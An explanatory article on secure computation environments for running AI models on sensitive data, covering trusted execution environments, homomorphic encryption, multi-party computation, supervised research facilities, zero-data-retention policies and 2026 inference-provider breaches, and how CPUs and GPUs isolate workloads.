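# Secure Computation Environments for AI on Sensitive Data

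## What a secure computation environment is

A secure computation environment is an arrangement for processing data without letting specified parties read or alter it. These parties often include the company that runs the computer. The environment may consist of special hardware, cryptography, or a guarded facility with rules and staff. In AI, such environments let a model work on data that its owner could not otherwise share. They also let the owner of a valuable model run it on other people's machines without disclosing it.

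Suppose a hospital wants a language model to read patient records and draft discharge letters. The model is too large for the hospital's own computers, so the hospital pays for access to one that runs in a company's data centre. The model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Running the trained model is called inference. The company's server turns the hospital's text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications, and produces the reply piece by piece.

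### Where the records lie open

Encryption software scrambles data using a key, which is a secret string of digits, and only someone who holds the right key can restore the data. The hospital can encrypt its disks, which protects data at rest. Its software can also encrypt each request before sending it over the network, which protects data in transit. Neither measure protects data in use, meaning data that a computer is processing, because a processor can't do useful calculations on data encrypted in the ordinary way.

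A patient record is encrypted on its way to the provider, but not while the model processes it. A program on the server decrypts the record and holds the readable text in main memory. The program then converts the text to numbers and copies them to a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic, whose memory also holds the model's weights. While the model generates its answer, the GPU stores intermediate results derived from the record in a working area called the key-value cache. The draft letter passes back through main memory, again readable, and the server encrypts it only when sending it out. If the operator has turned on request logging, the server also writes a copy of the record and the letter to a disk that the hospital does not control.

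A service can retain traces of a request even if it keeps no log. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) describes a service that reuses its key-value cache without clearing it properly, so entries left from one customer's medical-record request could affect the reply to the next customer.

Quite a few people and programs could read the record along the way. Cloud companies usually divide a server into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer, and run them with a program called a hypervisor. An ordinary hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it runs, and so can an administrator who controls it or an intruder who has taken over that administrator's account. Inside the virtual machine, the operating system can also read the memory of the programs running on it. A technician in the data centre can attach equipment to the server. If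 the hospital reaches the model through a reseller, the reseller's computers may handle the full text too.

A system's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a protection to hold. In an ordinary cloud, the hospital's trusted computing base includes the processors, their built-in firmware, the hypervisor, the operating system and the program that serves the model. In practice, the hospital also has to trust everyone who can administer them. A secure computation environment is largely meant to reduce how many of these components and people the hospital must trust.

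### What each party wants to hide

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties to an inference computation. The data owner, here the hospital, wants to keep the records and letters secret from everyone else. The model owner wants to keep the model's weights and architecture secret from everyone else, since anyone who copied them would have the product. The provider, which runs the machines, wants to host the service while assuring both customers that it cannot see the data or the model.

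Computation makes sensitive data hard to protect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the mathematical operations need direct access to the inputs and the weights, and produce unencrypted outputs. All three must therefore exist somewhere in usable form, and the practical question is who else can access them there.

One organisation can have more than one role. An AI company that serves its own model from its own data centre is both model owner and provider, so the hospital deals with a single company that controls everything except the records. If the hospital instead installs a purchased model on its own premises, it is both data owner and provider. Its records never leave the building, but the seller has to worry about the security of the model's weights. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records may become the owner of the adapted version.

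A system built for one of these cases does not automatically provide the protections another needs. A sealed machine that keeps the weights from the provider may still run a program, written by the model owner, that copies every prompt to a log. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that the data owner be able to check which program handles the data and where the data go inside it. A hospital that can't check this has to trust the model owner, however good the provider's hardware is.

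The model owner's concern goes beyond lost sales. A RAND study on securing model weights, summarised in the white paper, strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for models so dangerous that their weights must withstand theft attempts by states.

### Confidential computing and its alternatives

Three kinds of environment address the problem. Hardware isolation lets the processor work on readable data inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot enter. Computing on encrypted data uses mathematics to avoid exposing the data to any one machine. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting them, and secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Supervised facilities, such as the trusted research environments where approved researchers analyse health records,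 rely on staff to decide who may enter and to check every result before it leaves. The three kinds differ widely in speed and in whom the user must trust. In June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged homomorphic encryption not yet mature enough for AI inference at the scale and performance needed, which is why most work on private inference uses hardware isolation.

The hardware approach is called confidential computing. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group whose members include the main makers of the technology, defines it as protecting data in use by computing on them in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from all other software on the machine. Three of its properties matter to the hospital.

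- **Confidentiality.** Software outside the TEE cannot read its memory. This applies even to the operating system's core and the hypervisor. The hardware also disables debugging features through which an administrator could otherwise watch the program at work.
- **Integrity.** Software outside the TEE cannot change the data in it or the code that it runs.
- **Attestation.** The TEE can produce a signed report of which hardware and software it is running, and a distant party can check that report.

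Attestation uses two standard cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short string of digits that a computer calculates from a file of any length. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so the hash identifies the file. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. When software loads into a TEE, the hardware takes a hash of it, called a measurement, and signs a report containing the measurement. The signature traces back to the root of trust, a key and circuitry that the chip's maker built in. The hospital's computer sends the records only if the signature is valid and the measurement matches that of the program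 the hospital has approved.

Without that last step, isolation would be of little use to a remote customer. A provider could claim that an ordinary server is a TEE and read all the customer's data. A genuine TEE could also be running a program designed to leak the data.

With confidential computing, the hospital's trusted computing base no longer includes the hypervisor or the provider's administrators, but it still includes the chip maker and all the software inside the TEE. The technology does not protect against loss of service, so the provider can still switch the machine off. Its designers generally do not aim to stop attackers who have long, invasive access to the chip. Researchers have also broken particular TEEs in several ways.

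The technology reached large AI models in stages. Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in 2015, first on processors for personal computers. SGX isolates all or part of a single application, and developers generally had to write or rework software to suit it. Intel later dropped it from its PC chips but kept it on servers. Later technologies isolated a whole virtual machine, so customers could move existing software into it with few changes. IBM offered these confidential virtual machines on its mainframes in 2020, AMD followed with SEV-SNP in 2021, and Intel with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) in 2023. All of these protected work on the central processor, but large language models do most of their work on GPUs. Nvidia closed much of that gap with the H100 family of GPUs, introduced in 2022 with a confidential computing mode. Apple, through Private Cloud Compute, and the start-up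 Tinfoil now offer AI services built on TEEs, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, as Miller reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026).

### A promise not to keep the data

The hospital could more simply get a promise from the provider. Many providers offer one called "zero data retention" (ZDR). OpenRouter, an aggregator that passes customers' requests on to many inference providers, defines the term strictly. Under its *Zero Data Retention* policy, a provider does not store the data for any length of time.

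Actual ZDR terms can be looser. OpenAI excludes customers' content from its abuse-monitoring logs under ZDR, but some of its functions may still store data they need to work. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, the company also keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report. ZDR is also not always available. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an Anthropic rule under which the company kept data for 30 days when businesses used its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic later announced that it would soften the rule.

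Whatever its terms, a ZDR agreement is a contractual guarantee. The provider can still read and store the records but promises not to. If the provider breaks that promise, the hospital may have a claim against it, but only if the hospital finds out. Kang notes that ZDR arrangements are policies, and that users have no evidence that the software handling their requests enforces them. A technical guarantee is meant to remove the provider's ability to read or store the records.

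A good deal of evidence on how well such promises are kept emerged in November 2026. The security company Dragos had sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use those keys, so any attempt meant that someone had read the prompt. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Dragos's chief research officer, HD Moore (2026), reported breaches at three providers, theft of prompts, and ignored ZDR settings.

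None of the three providers knew of its breach until Dragos contacted it, Constantin reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (2026). In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October and tried some of the planted keys within hours. The same machines were serving real customers, whose requests the attackers almost certainly copied too. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention (ZDR), according to the community news site anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

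A provider could honour ZDR fully and still have the hospital's records stolen because, as Moore wrote, a privacy flag doesn't help against an attacker who is already inside. An intruder on the server can copy a request while the model is processing it.

Dragos also found leaks that required no break-in. One marketplace sends each request to the cheapest seller, and sellers there could switch on logging and keep customers' prompts. The systems of one Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". The Chinese developer MiniMax later explained that its security monitoring had extracted and stored links from forwarded requests, including ZDR requests, and had opened some of them. MiniMax disabled the mechanism on the routes it had identified and said it had found no sign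 that prompts or replies had otherwise reached third parties.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) describes the aggregator's response. OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, which are providers' access points for particular models. Some withdrawals were precautions, so 125 is not a count of violations. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself, and the company is adapting Dragos's method to run its own checks.

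Dragos's results are best read as a minimum failure rate for the services it tested, since a thief who read the prompts and left the bait alone would have gone unnoticed. They do not give a failure rate for the industry.

A separate case that month involved a broken promise in the narrow sense. The software company Notion had used Fireworks AI, an inference provider, under a contract that ruled out data retention. Attackers got into Fireworks in October, and Notion learned while investigating that Fireworks had retained data anyway, according to Notion's help page as reported in Cornelißen's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026). The attackers stole data that included transcripts of customers' chats with Notion's AI assistant. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) puts the share of affected workspaces below 1 percent. It also shows that a customer may learn the facts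 slowly. Fireworks first told Notion on 2 November that attackers had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data, and raised the possibility that customer data were involved only on 6 November.

A TEE addresses both weaknesses in principle. It keeps the provider's administrators, and intruders with administrator access, from seeing records in use, and attestation lets the hospital check that the server is running the approved program. Miller therefore describes private inference as a way for a provider to give evidence that it follows its retention policy. But TEE-based providers also had security failures that same month. Phala, which runs only TEE-based inference, was apparently among the three providers that OpenRouter removed. The breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, so the TEE did not protect it. At another TEE-based provider, an intruder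 exploited a flaw in the model-serving software and could have observed requests in confidential mode, according to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026). The hospital would therefore need to verify that the hardware protection is switched on and that the program inside it handles the records safely after decrypting them.

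## Choosing the kind of environment

The right kind of environment for a project depends on what needs protecting and from whom. Security engineers call a written description of this a threat model. A team can draw one up for an AI system in four steps.

1. List the assets. The hospital's are its patient records, the draft letters and everything the server derives from them, such as the key-value cache. A model owner would add the weights. A model that someone trains on the records is an asset too, because it may reproduce parts of them.
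2. For each asset, name the parties that must not read or alter it. Candidates include the provider's staff, intruders, other customers on the same server, the model owner, the chip maker and the people who will use the results.
3. For each of those parties, write down what it could do. Which software does it control? Can it touch the machine, and for how long? Which courts or agencies could order it to hand data over?
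4. Look for the kind of environment that stops those parties from doing those things, at a speed the project can live with.

The properties to write down include integrity and availability (the service keeps running) as well as secrecy. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) distinguish the three in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* and point out that different technologies provide different subsets of them. A blockchain guards against tampering and outages but does not by itself keep data secret. Homomorphic encryption hides the hospital's input from the server but does not by itself prove that the server ran the right model.

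The threat model should list legal orders separately, because even an honest provider may have to comply with one. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid order can make a provider under US jurisdiction produce data it controls, even if the servers are abroad. A provider that holds only encrypted data and no key can't produce readable records. A provider that runs a TEE can't read the records either, though an authority might order it to load different software. That software would have a different measurement, so a hospital that checks attestation would stop sending records. The chip maker remains a weak point, since anyone who controls its signing keys could make a fake TEE pass attestation.

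The third step usually settles the choice. If the hospital is worried about the operator's software and staff, a TEE protects against them. If it is also worried about the chip maker, or about someone who could work on the server undisturbed for days, it needs cryptography that does not rely on the server's hardware for secrecy. If it is worried that an analyst might misuse the records, it needs a supervised facility. Neither a TEE nor cryptography does much about that, because the analyst is supposed to see the results and often the data as well.

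Yaluhin (2026), in *SoK*, scored five families of protection on performance, usefulness and fit to the threat model, and none did well on all three. Yaluhin advises choosing by the constraint that the application most needs to keep.

### Splitting a secret between parties

Secure multi-party computation requires trusting two or more organisations not to pool what they hold, instead of trusting one machine. Suppose a model has to process a patient's test result, 42, without revealing it to either of two servers. The hospital's computer picks a random number from 0 to 999, say 617, and sends it to server A. It sends 425 to server B. The two shares add up to 1,042, but the servers work modulo 1,000, keeping only the last three digits, so the total is 42. The 617 reveals nothing about the result to server A, because every possible result matches some share that B might hold.

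Now the model multiplies the test result by a public weight of 3. Server A calculates 3 × 617 = 1,851 and keeps 851. Server B calculates 3 × 425 = 1,275 and keeps 275. Each sends its answer to the hospital, which adds 851 and 275, drops the leading digit of 1,126 and gets 126, or 3 × 42. The servers can add numbers the same way. Much of a neural network's arithmetic is multiplying inputs by weights and adding the products. As long as the weights are public, the servers can do all of that without exchanging messages.

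Multiplying two secrets is harder. If the weight is a secret 7, each server holds one share of 42 and one share of 7. The product then includes A's share of one number times B's share of the other, which neither server can calculate alone. The usual solution, which the cryptographer Donald Beaver published in 1991, relies on random numbers prepared in advance. Say the servers already hold shares of 20, of 5 and of their product, 100, without knowing any of the three. Together they reveal the differences 42 − 20 = 22 and 7 − 5 = 2, which give nothing away because 20 and 5 are random. The product follows:

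42 × 7 = 100 + (22 × 5) + (2 × 20) + (22 × 2) = 294

Each server can calculate its share of the right-hand side from what it holds. But the servers have had to exchange messages and use a set of random numbers that they must never reuse. Making the weights public does not remove the problem, because in the attention step, where a language model relates each word to the others, it multiplies numbers derived from the prompt by one another.

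The non-linear layers usually require even more work. Between its multiplications, a neural network applies functions that are not simple sums or products, such as setting negative numbers to zero or turning scores into probabilities. Server A learns nothing from its share, 617, about whether the full number is negative. In one common method, the servers convert their shares into shares of single bits and then do the comparison in stages, many of which require messages. Large matrix multiplications account for most of the work in ordinary inference, but Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) note in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that the non-linear steps dominate when cryptography is used.

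Exchanging this many messages is slow when the servers are far apart. In *Beyond Latency*, Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) modelled a round trip of 70 milliseconds between distant sites and 0.02 milliseconds on a local network, so a thousand successive exchanges would take 70 seconds between distant sites and 0.02 seconds locally. Putting both servers in one building avoids this delay but weakens the protection. As Huang and colleagues point out, it is difficult to guarantee that the parties won't collude if one provider controls both machines.

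Designers can move much of the work to a preparation phase. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) gives two servers special keys in advance, which let them evaluate non-linear functions with few messages. It ran BERT models, which analyse text but do not write it, and GPT-style models 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as the best earlier system of this type. Its keys are 20 to 24 percent smaller, but each key works only once. Huang and colleagues found that generating and distributing such keys involves gigabytes of data and accounts for most of the overhead of this approach.

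Most of these protocols also assume that every party follows the rules but may try to learn what it can from the messages it sees. Protecting against a party that cheats adds considerably more overhead.

### Calculating on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The hospital encrypts the record, the server runs the model on the encrypted record without the key, and the hospital decrypts the result.

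A toy version shows how this is possible. The hospital chooses a secret key, 734,159. To encrypt the number 4, its computer multiplies 4 by 100, adds a little random noise, say 3, and then adds 25 copies of the key to get 18,354,378. To decrypt that, the computer divides by the key and keeps the remainder, 403, then divides the remainder by 100 and rounds to get 4. Encrypting 5 in the same way, with noise of 2 and 31 copies of the key, gives 22,759,431.

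The server adds the two encrypted numbers and gets 41,113,809. The hospital divides this by the key, which leaves a remainder of 905, then divides the remainder by 100 to get 9.05, which rounds to 9. The server has added 4 and 5 without knowing either number. It can also multiply the encrypted numbers. The remainder is then 403 × 502 = 202,306. Both numbers carried a factor of 100, so the hospital divides by 10,000 and gets 20.23, which rounds to 20.

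The noise protects the key. Without it, two encryptions of the same number would differ by an exact multiple of the key, and an attacker could work out the key from a few such pairs. But the noise grows as the server calculates. In the example, it caused an error of 0.05 in the sum and 0.23 in the product. Multiplication can also make the numbers too large for the key. If the server multiplied once more by the encrypted 4, the remainder would need to be more than 81 million, which is larger than the key, so decryption would produce nonsense.

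Real schemes rest on different and much stronger mathematics, but they have the same limit. After a certain number of multiplications, the server must refresh the encrypted data by bootstrapping, which roughly means running the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted form of the key. A language model needs many refreshes. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, needed 11,751 of them for each generated token (a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word). Optimisation cut the refreshes to 1,072 and the time per token from 4,715 seconds to 544, on H100 GPUs. The system is unusually strict because it also picks each next token under encryption, so that the user's computer can stay offline.

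Homomorphic encryption adds overhead beyond bootstrapping. Encrypted data take up far more memory than readable data. The schemes commonly used for language models also offer only addition and multiplication, so programmers have to replace the model's non-linear functions with polynomials that approximate them over a limited range. A wider range needs a higher-degree polynomial and therefore more multiplications. Language models occasionally produce very large internal values, so the polynomial has to cover a wider range for every value.

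### What the measurements show

A language model first processes the whole prompt and then generates the reply token by token. Published timings often cover only one of these phases. Most recent tests of homomorphic encryption use versions of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The largest models are more than a hundred times that size.

Reading an encrypted prompt has become much faster within a year. In January 2026, *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reported 85 seconds on eight RTX 4090 GPUs for a prompt of up to 4,096 tokens, of which only the last 128 were encrypted. By November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 could read a 128-token prompt in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. An earlier system, *Cerium* (2025), took 134 seconds for the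 same task on eight newer B200 GPUs, according to slides by Park and colleagues. A fully open-source version took 366 seconds on one H100, according to the Themis paper (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

Generation is the larger obstacle, because the delay recurs with every token. Park and colleagues' January system took 33 seconds per token. Their slides list one second between tokens on eight RTX 5090 GPUs but don't describe the test. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reported less than 100 seconds per token for Llama 3 on a GPU. Later that year, *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *Cachemir*, reimplemented Cachemir in its own software and estimated 8.2 to 9.8 minutes per token on one A100. The estimate for ROSETTA's improved method was 5.2 to 6.8 minutes. Both estimates are sums of timings of the model's components.

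A 300-word discharge letter is about 400 tokens, which would take the January system nearly four hours and ROSETTA about a day and a half. At one second per token it would take less than seven minutes, so the one-second figure deserves independent testing. In *SoK*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20 homomorphic systems and found them roughly ten thousand times slower than ordinary inference. Only a fifth of the systems both ran an unmodified standard model and kept the entire prompt encrypted. Several of these researchers work for Duality Technologies, which sells encrypted-computing products, yet they call the method impractical for many applications in which a person waits for the answer.

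The evidence for multi-party computation on large models is thinner. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the first system to run a 7-billion-parameter model took about five minutes per token with three parties, and that most tests stop at models the size of BERT. The method works much better on small models designed for it. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates how a drug candidate interacts with a protein. Its designers made secure inference fast by using only 12,624 comparisons per prediction and splitting large input sets into batches that fit in memory. Even so, each prediction uses up more than 10 megabytes of keys on each server.

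Buyers should be wary of rankings in this field. Das and colleagues examined 62 systems that run language models or similar networks under cryptographic protection, and found directly comparable results for only one of the 1,891 possible pairs. Some papers leave out the preparation phase, and some assume an unusually fast network. Some systems protect only the prompt, while others also protect the weights. The largest model in any of the 62 systems had 13 billion parameters. For models with about 70 billion, they project minutes to hours of computing per token and terabytes of data transfer for the initial set-up.

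The slowdown from TEEs is in a different range. *SpliTEE* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 4 billion parameters ran 14 times slower inside Intel's TDX than on an unprotected GPU. They ran 13 times slower on an unprotected CPU, so almost all of the slowdown came from the lack of a GPU. In *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice*, Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues (2026) recommend TEEs for large-scale use today and treat homomorphic encryption as a long-term goal. Huang and colleagues expect future hardware to help homomorphic encryption more than multi-party computation, because computing power usually improves faster than communication.

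### Supervised facilities and what the law requires

Hospitals, statistical offices and universities had been sharing sensitive data for research long before any of this technology was usable. Their method is to bring the researcher to the data. Many facilities organise their rules around the "Five Safes", a framework that the UK's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s:

- **Safe projects.** A panel decides whether the proposed use is lawful, ethical and of public benefit.
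- **Safe people.** Researchers complete training, and they or their institutions sign an agreement with penalties for misuse.
- **Safe data.** Staff remove names and other identifying details that the project does not need.
- **Safe settings.** Researchers work only on the facility's systems and cannot copy the data out.
- **Safe outputs.** Staff check results before release.

The five work together. A facility with strict settings can offer more detailed data than one that lets researchers download files, for example.

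In the UK such a facility is usually called a trusted research environment, or a secure data environment in the English health service. The SAIL Databank in Wales gives approved researchers remote access to linked, de-identified health records. OpenSAFELY, which works with family doctors' records in England, is stricter. Researchers write their programs using dummy data and the platform runs them on the real records, so the researchers never browse an individual patient's file. An AI project can run in either kind of facility if the facility has suitable GPUs, but the software brought in and the results taken out must pass through the facility's controls.

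EU law calls a facility of this type a secure processing environment. The Data Governance Act of 2022 covers the reuse of protected data held by public bodies, such as personal data and trade secrets. A public body may require users to work remotely inside an environment that it provides or controls. If remote access would endanger other people's rights, the body may require users to work at a physical site. The Act's definition covers the organisation around the computers as well as the computers. The operator must be able to determine and supervise all processing of the data, including display, storage, download and export. Public bodies must reserve the right to check the results and to prohibit the use of any that would endanger third parties' rights.

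Under the European Health Data Space Regulation of 2025, national health data access bodies will issue permits for research access to health records and may provide the data only through a secure processing environment. The operator must admit only the people named in the permit, give each an individual identity and keep access logs for at least a year. It must also use state-of-the-art measures to reduce the risk of unauthorised reading or copying. Users may download only non-personal data, and the access body must check each download. Most of these rules apply from March 2029. The European Commission is due to set detailed technical requirements by March 2027.

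Neither regulation requires a TEE. A TEE alone would not meet the legal definition, because it is designed to stop an operator from seeing the data, whereas the law requires an operator who can supervise everything. An environment can do both if the excluded operator and the supervising operator are different organisations. For example, a health data access body can supervise researchers inside a confidential virtual machine while the hardware stops the cloud company that owns the server from seeing the data.

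### The kinds compared

The table compares the options for work with language models.

| Kind of environment | What the user must trust | Speed | Largest practical model | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | The chip maker and all software inside the TEE | Fast enough for live chat on a GPU with its own protected mode | Large models, within the limits of the protected GPUs | Message sizes and timing; data in use, if an attacker exploits a side channel or breaks the hardware |
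| Homomorphic encryption | The mathematics, the encryption software and the user's own computer; the server to run the right model | Seconds to minutes per token at 7 to 8 billion parameters | Small text classifiers; tests reach 8 billion parameters | Prompt length and running time; usually the weights, to the server |
| Secure multi-party computation | At least one party not to collude, and usually all parties to follow the protocol | Fast for small purpose-built models; minutes per token at 7 billion parameters | Small purpose-built models; tests reach 13 billion parameters | Input sizes and message traffic; in many designs, the weights |
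| Supervised facility | The operator, its staff and the approved users | Ordinary computing speed, plus waiting time for approval and checks | Whatever the facility's hardware can run | Data to the operator and often to the users |

The entries on exposure are worth checking because designs can leave gaps in protection. Fan and colleagues, for example, treat the prompt's length, the running time and the model's weights as public, and do not defend against a server that departs from the protocol. Yaluhin found that every TEE scheme he surveyed ignored the side channels to which it was most exposed.

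Two other methods are often marketed alongside these environments but solve different problems. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model by sending model updates to a coordinator while keeping their raw data on their own systems, although the updates can still reveal something about the data. Differential privacy adds a calibrated amount of random noise to a calculation so that its results reveal little about any one person, regardless of who runs the machine.

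### Three cases

Suppose a clinic wants to send patient notes to a large hosted model and get a draft letter back within seconds. It does not trust the provider's administrators, intruders or any reseller in between, any of whom could gain software access. Homomorphic encryption would take too long, even with a much smaller model than the clinic wants. Multi-party computation would require at least two independent companies to run the service together. The clinic should therefore choose a service that runs in a TEE, including on the GPU, and have its own software check the attestation before each session. If its threat model includes a state agency with long physical access to the provider's servers, it should instead run a smaller model on its own premises. A clinic that needs only a classifier, for instance to sort messages by urgency, has more options, since You et al. ran BERT-base under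 homomorphic encryption in 15 seconds on one H100.

Two banks want to train a fraud detector on both banks' transactions, but each must keep its customers' data from the other bank and from the cloud provider. With multi-party computation, the banks can run the two servers themselves, which the clinic could not do. Neither bank then has to trust two outside companies not to collude, and neither has a reason to give away its own customers' data. But training repeats the model's calculations many times over millions of transactions, which multiplies the overhead measured for inference. For a simple statistical model, the banks should run a trial with made-up data to see whether training is fast enough. For a neural network of any size, a TEE is the better choice. Both banks review the training program and agree on its measurement, and each releases the key to its data only to a TEE that attests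 to that measurement. Both banks will receive the trained model, so they also need to limit what it reveals about the other bank's customers.

Suppose a university wants to study the health records of a whole country. The record holder's main worry is now the research team, which could copy records or try to identify a patient. Hiding the data from the server would not prevent this, so the project belongs in a supervised facility. In the EU, the Health Data Space rules will require such a facility for access under their permits. If the facility rents its servers from a cloud company, it should add a TEE to prevent that company from seeing the data. The university should ask early whether the facility has enough GPUs and whether it will release trained weights, since a model that has memorised patients' details may count as personal data.

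## How processors and GPUs isolate a workload

In a protected AI service, work passes between the main processor (CPU) and the GPU, so current servers combine a protected area on each. An Intel or AMD CPU isolates a confidential virtual machine, and an Nvidia GPU blocks outside access to most of its memory. Software inside the virtual machine checks the GPU and sets up an encrypted channel to it, because the provider could tap the connection between the two chips.

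### The route of one prompt

The table follows a prompt from the hospital's computer to a single GPU, and the reply back again.

| Stage | State of the text | Who holds the key |
|---|---|---|
| Network, from the hospital to the server | Encrypted | The hospital's computer and the program in the virtual machine |
| Network card and shared memory on the server | Still encrypted with the same key | The same two |
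| Private memory of the virtual machine | Encrypted in the memory chips, readable to software in the virtual machine | The CPU hardware |
| Bounce buffer and the connection to the GPU | Encrypted with a new key | The GPU driver in the virtual machine, and the GPU |
| GPU memory and computing cores | Readable | Nobody; a firewall in the GPU keeps outsiders away |
| Return to the virtual machine | Encrypted | The driver and the GPU, with a separate key for this direction |
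| Network, back to the hospital | Encrypted | The hospital's computer and the program in the virtual machine |

The text is therefore readable only inside the virtual machine and the GPU on its route. This holds only if the network encryption ends inside the virtual machine. Many web services end it earlier, at a separate machine that distributes requests among servers. A provider that does so can read the prompt before it reaches the TEE.

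The weights take a similar route when the service starts. They can be stored on disk, encrypted with a key that the model owner controls. The program decrypts them inside the virtual machine, and the driver encrypts them again before sending them to the GPU. They then normally stay in GPU memory, so the driver does not have to send them again for each prompt.

### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

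Intel's SGX puts all or part of one application in a protected region of memory called an enclave. The trusted computing base is small, containing little more than the processor and the code in the enclave. But enclave code cannot call the operating system directly, so developers generally have to rework their software. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) attributes SGX's slow adoption to complex development, limited software compatibility and reduced speed.

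Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP avoid most of that work by isolating a whole virtual machine, but the hospital then has to trust much more software, including the virtual machine's operating system, its drivers and every library the model server loads. Nvidia's confidential mode requires a confidential virtual machine, so a service that needs a protected GPU also has this larger trusted computing base.

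In both designs, a circuit in the processor encrypts the virtual machine's data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The processor creates the key for that virtual machine and does not reveal it to software. Someone who taps the memory chips gets only encrypted data.

Encryption alone would not stop a hypervisor from interfering. Memory is divided into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and a hypervisor normally decides which physical page stores each of the virtual machine's pages. If the virtual machine's page 7 is stored in physical page 900 and its page 12 in physical page 950, a malicious hypervisor could redirect page 7 to physical page 950. The processor would decrypt that page correctly, because it belongs to the same virtual machine, and the program would continue with the wrong data.

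SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that records, for every physical page, which virtual machine owns it and the address assigned to it in that machine. When the program accesses page 7, the processor finds that physical page 950 is registered as page 12 and blocks the access. The processor also uses the table to stop the hypervisor from writing to pages that belong to a virtual machine.

In TDX, this job is done by the TDX module, an Intel-signed program that runs in a special processor mode between the hypervisor and the virtual machines. The hypervisor must go through the module to create, run or delete a confidential virtual machine. The module keeps the address tables for private memory. It also saves and clears the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the numbers in current use, before it returns control to the hypervisor. TDX can also store a check code with the data in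 memory, and the processor shuts down the virtual machine if the code no longer matches. SEV-SNP has no such code and relies on its ownership table.

### What the hypervisor and administrators can still do

The provider's hypervisor still allocates processor time and runs the network connection, so the provider can slow or stop the virtual machine, cut off its network or disconnect its GPU. The provider can also see when the virtual machine is busy, how much memory it has, and the size and timing of every encrypted packet. If the service streams its reply, the packet timing shows when each piece leaves.

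A hypervisor can also answer the virtual machine's requests incorrectly, for example with a wrong file length or an old copy of a disk block. Software inside the virtual machine has to check everything that arrives from outside, including data from devices.

The provider's management software can be a larger weakness. Many providers use Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs across large numbers of servers. In *Confidential Computing for AI*, Nvidia recommends running each group of programs in its own lightweight confidential virtual machine and unpacking the software only inside it. But as Schambach and colleagues point out, a Kubernetes administrator normally has a command that opens a session inside a running program's environment. An administrator who used it would have full rights inside the protected area, and memory encryption would not stop them.

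Their remedy is to protect secrets at the application level as well. A separate service, itself in a TEE, releases decryption keys only to a program with the approved measurement, and the operating system in the virtual machine cannot copy the program's memory. Two of the researchers work for Scontain, which develops the software they used. A hospital can at least ask whether the provider's administrators can open a session in the virtual machine, and what in the measured software prevents it.

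### Starting a GPU in confidential mode

Nvidia built the confidential mode into its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200. The company's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the start-up, which has five main steps.

1. An administrator switches on the mode with a setting stored on the GPU, then resets the GPU. The provider's own staff can do this, because the GPU's signed report shows which mode it is in.
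2. The GPU starts its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. It runs only firmware that carries Nvidia's signature.
3. The GPU blocks access from outside to its protected memory and to most of its control registers.
4. The driver inside the confidential virtual machine and the GPU's firmware agree on a shared secret. They use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive the same secret from messages that an eavesdropper can read without learning it.
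5. The virtual machine checks the GPU's signed report. Only then can programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for GPU computing, run on the GPU.

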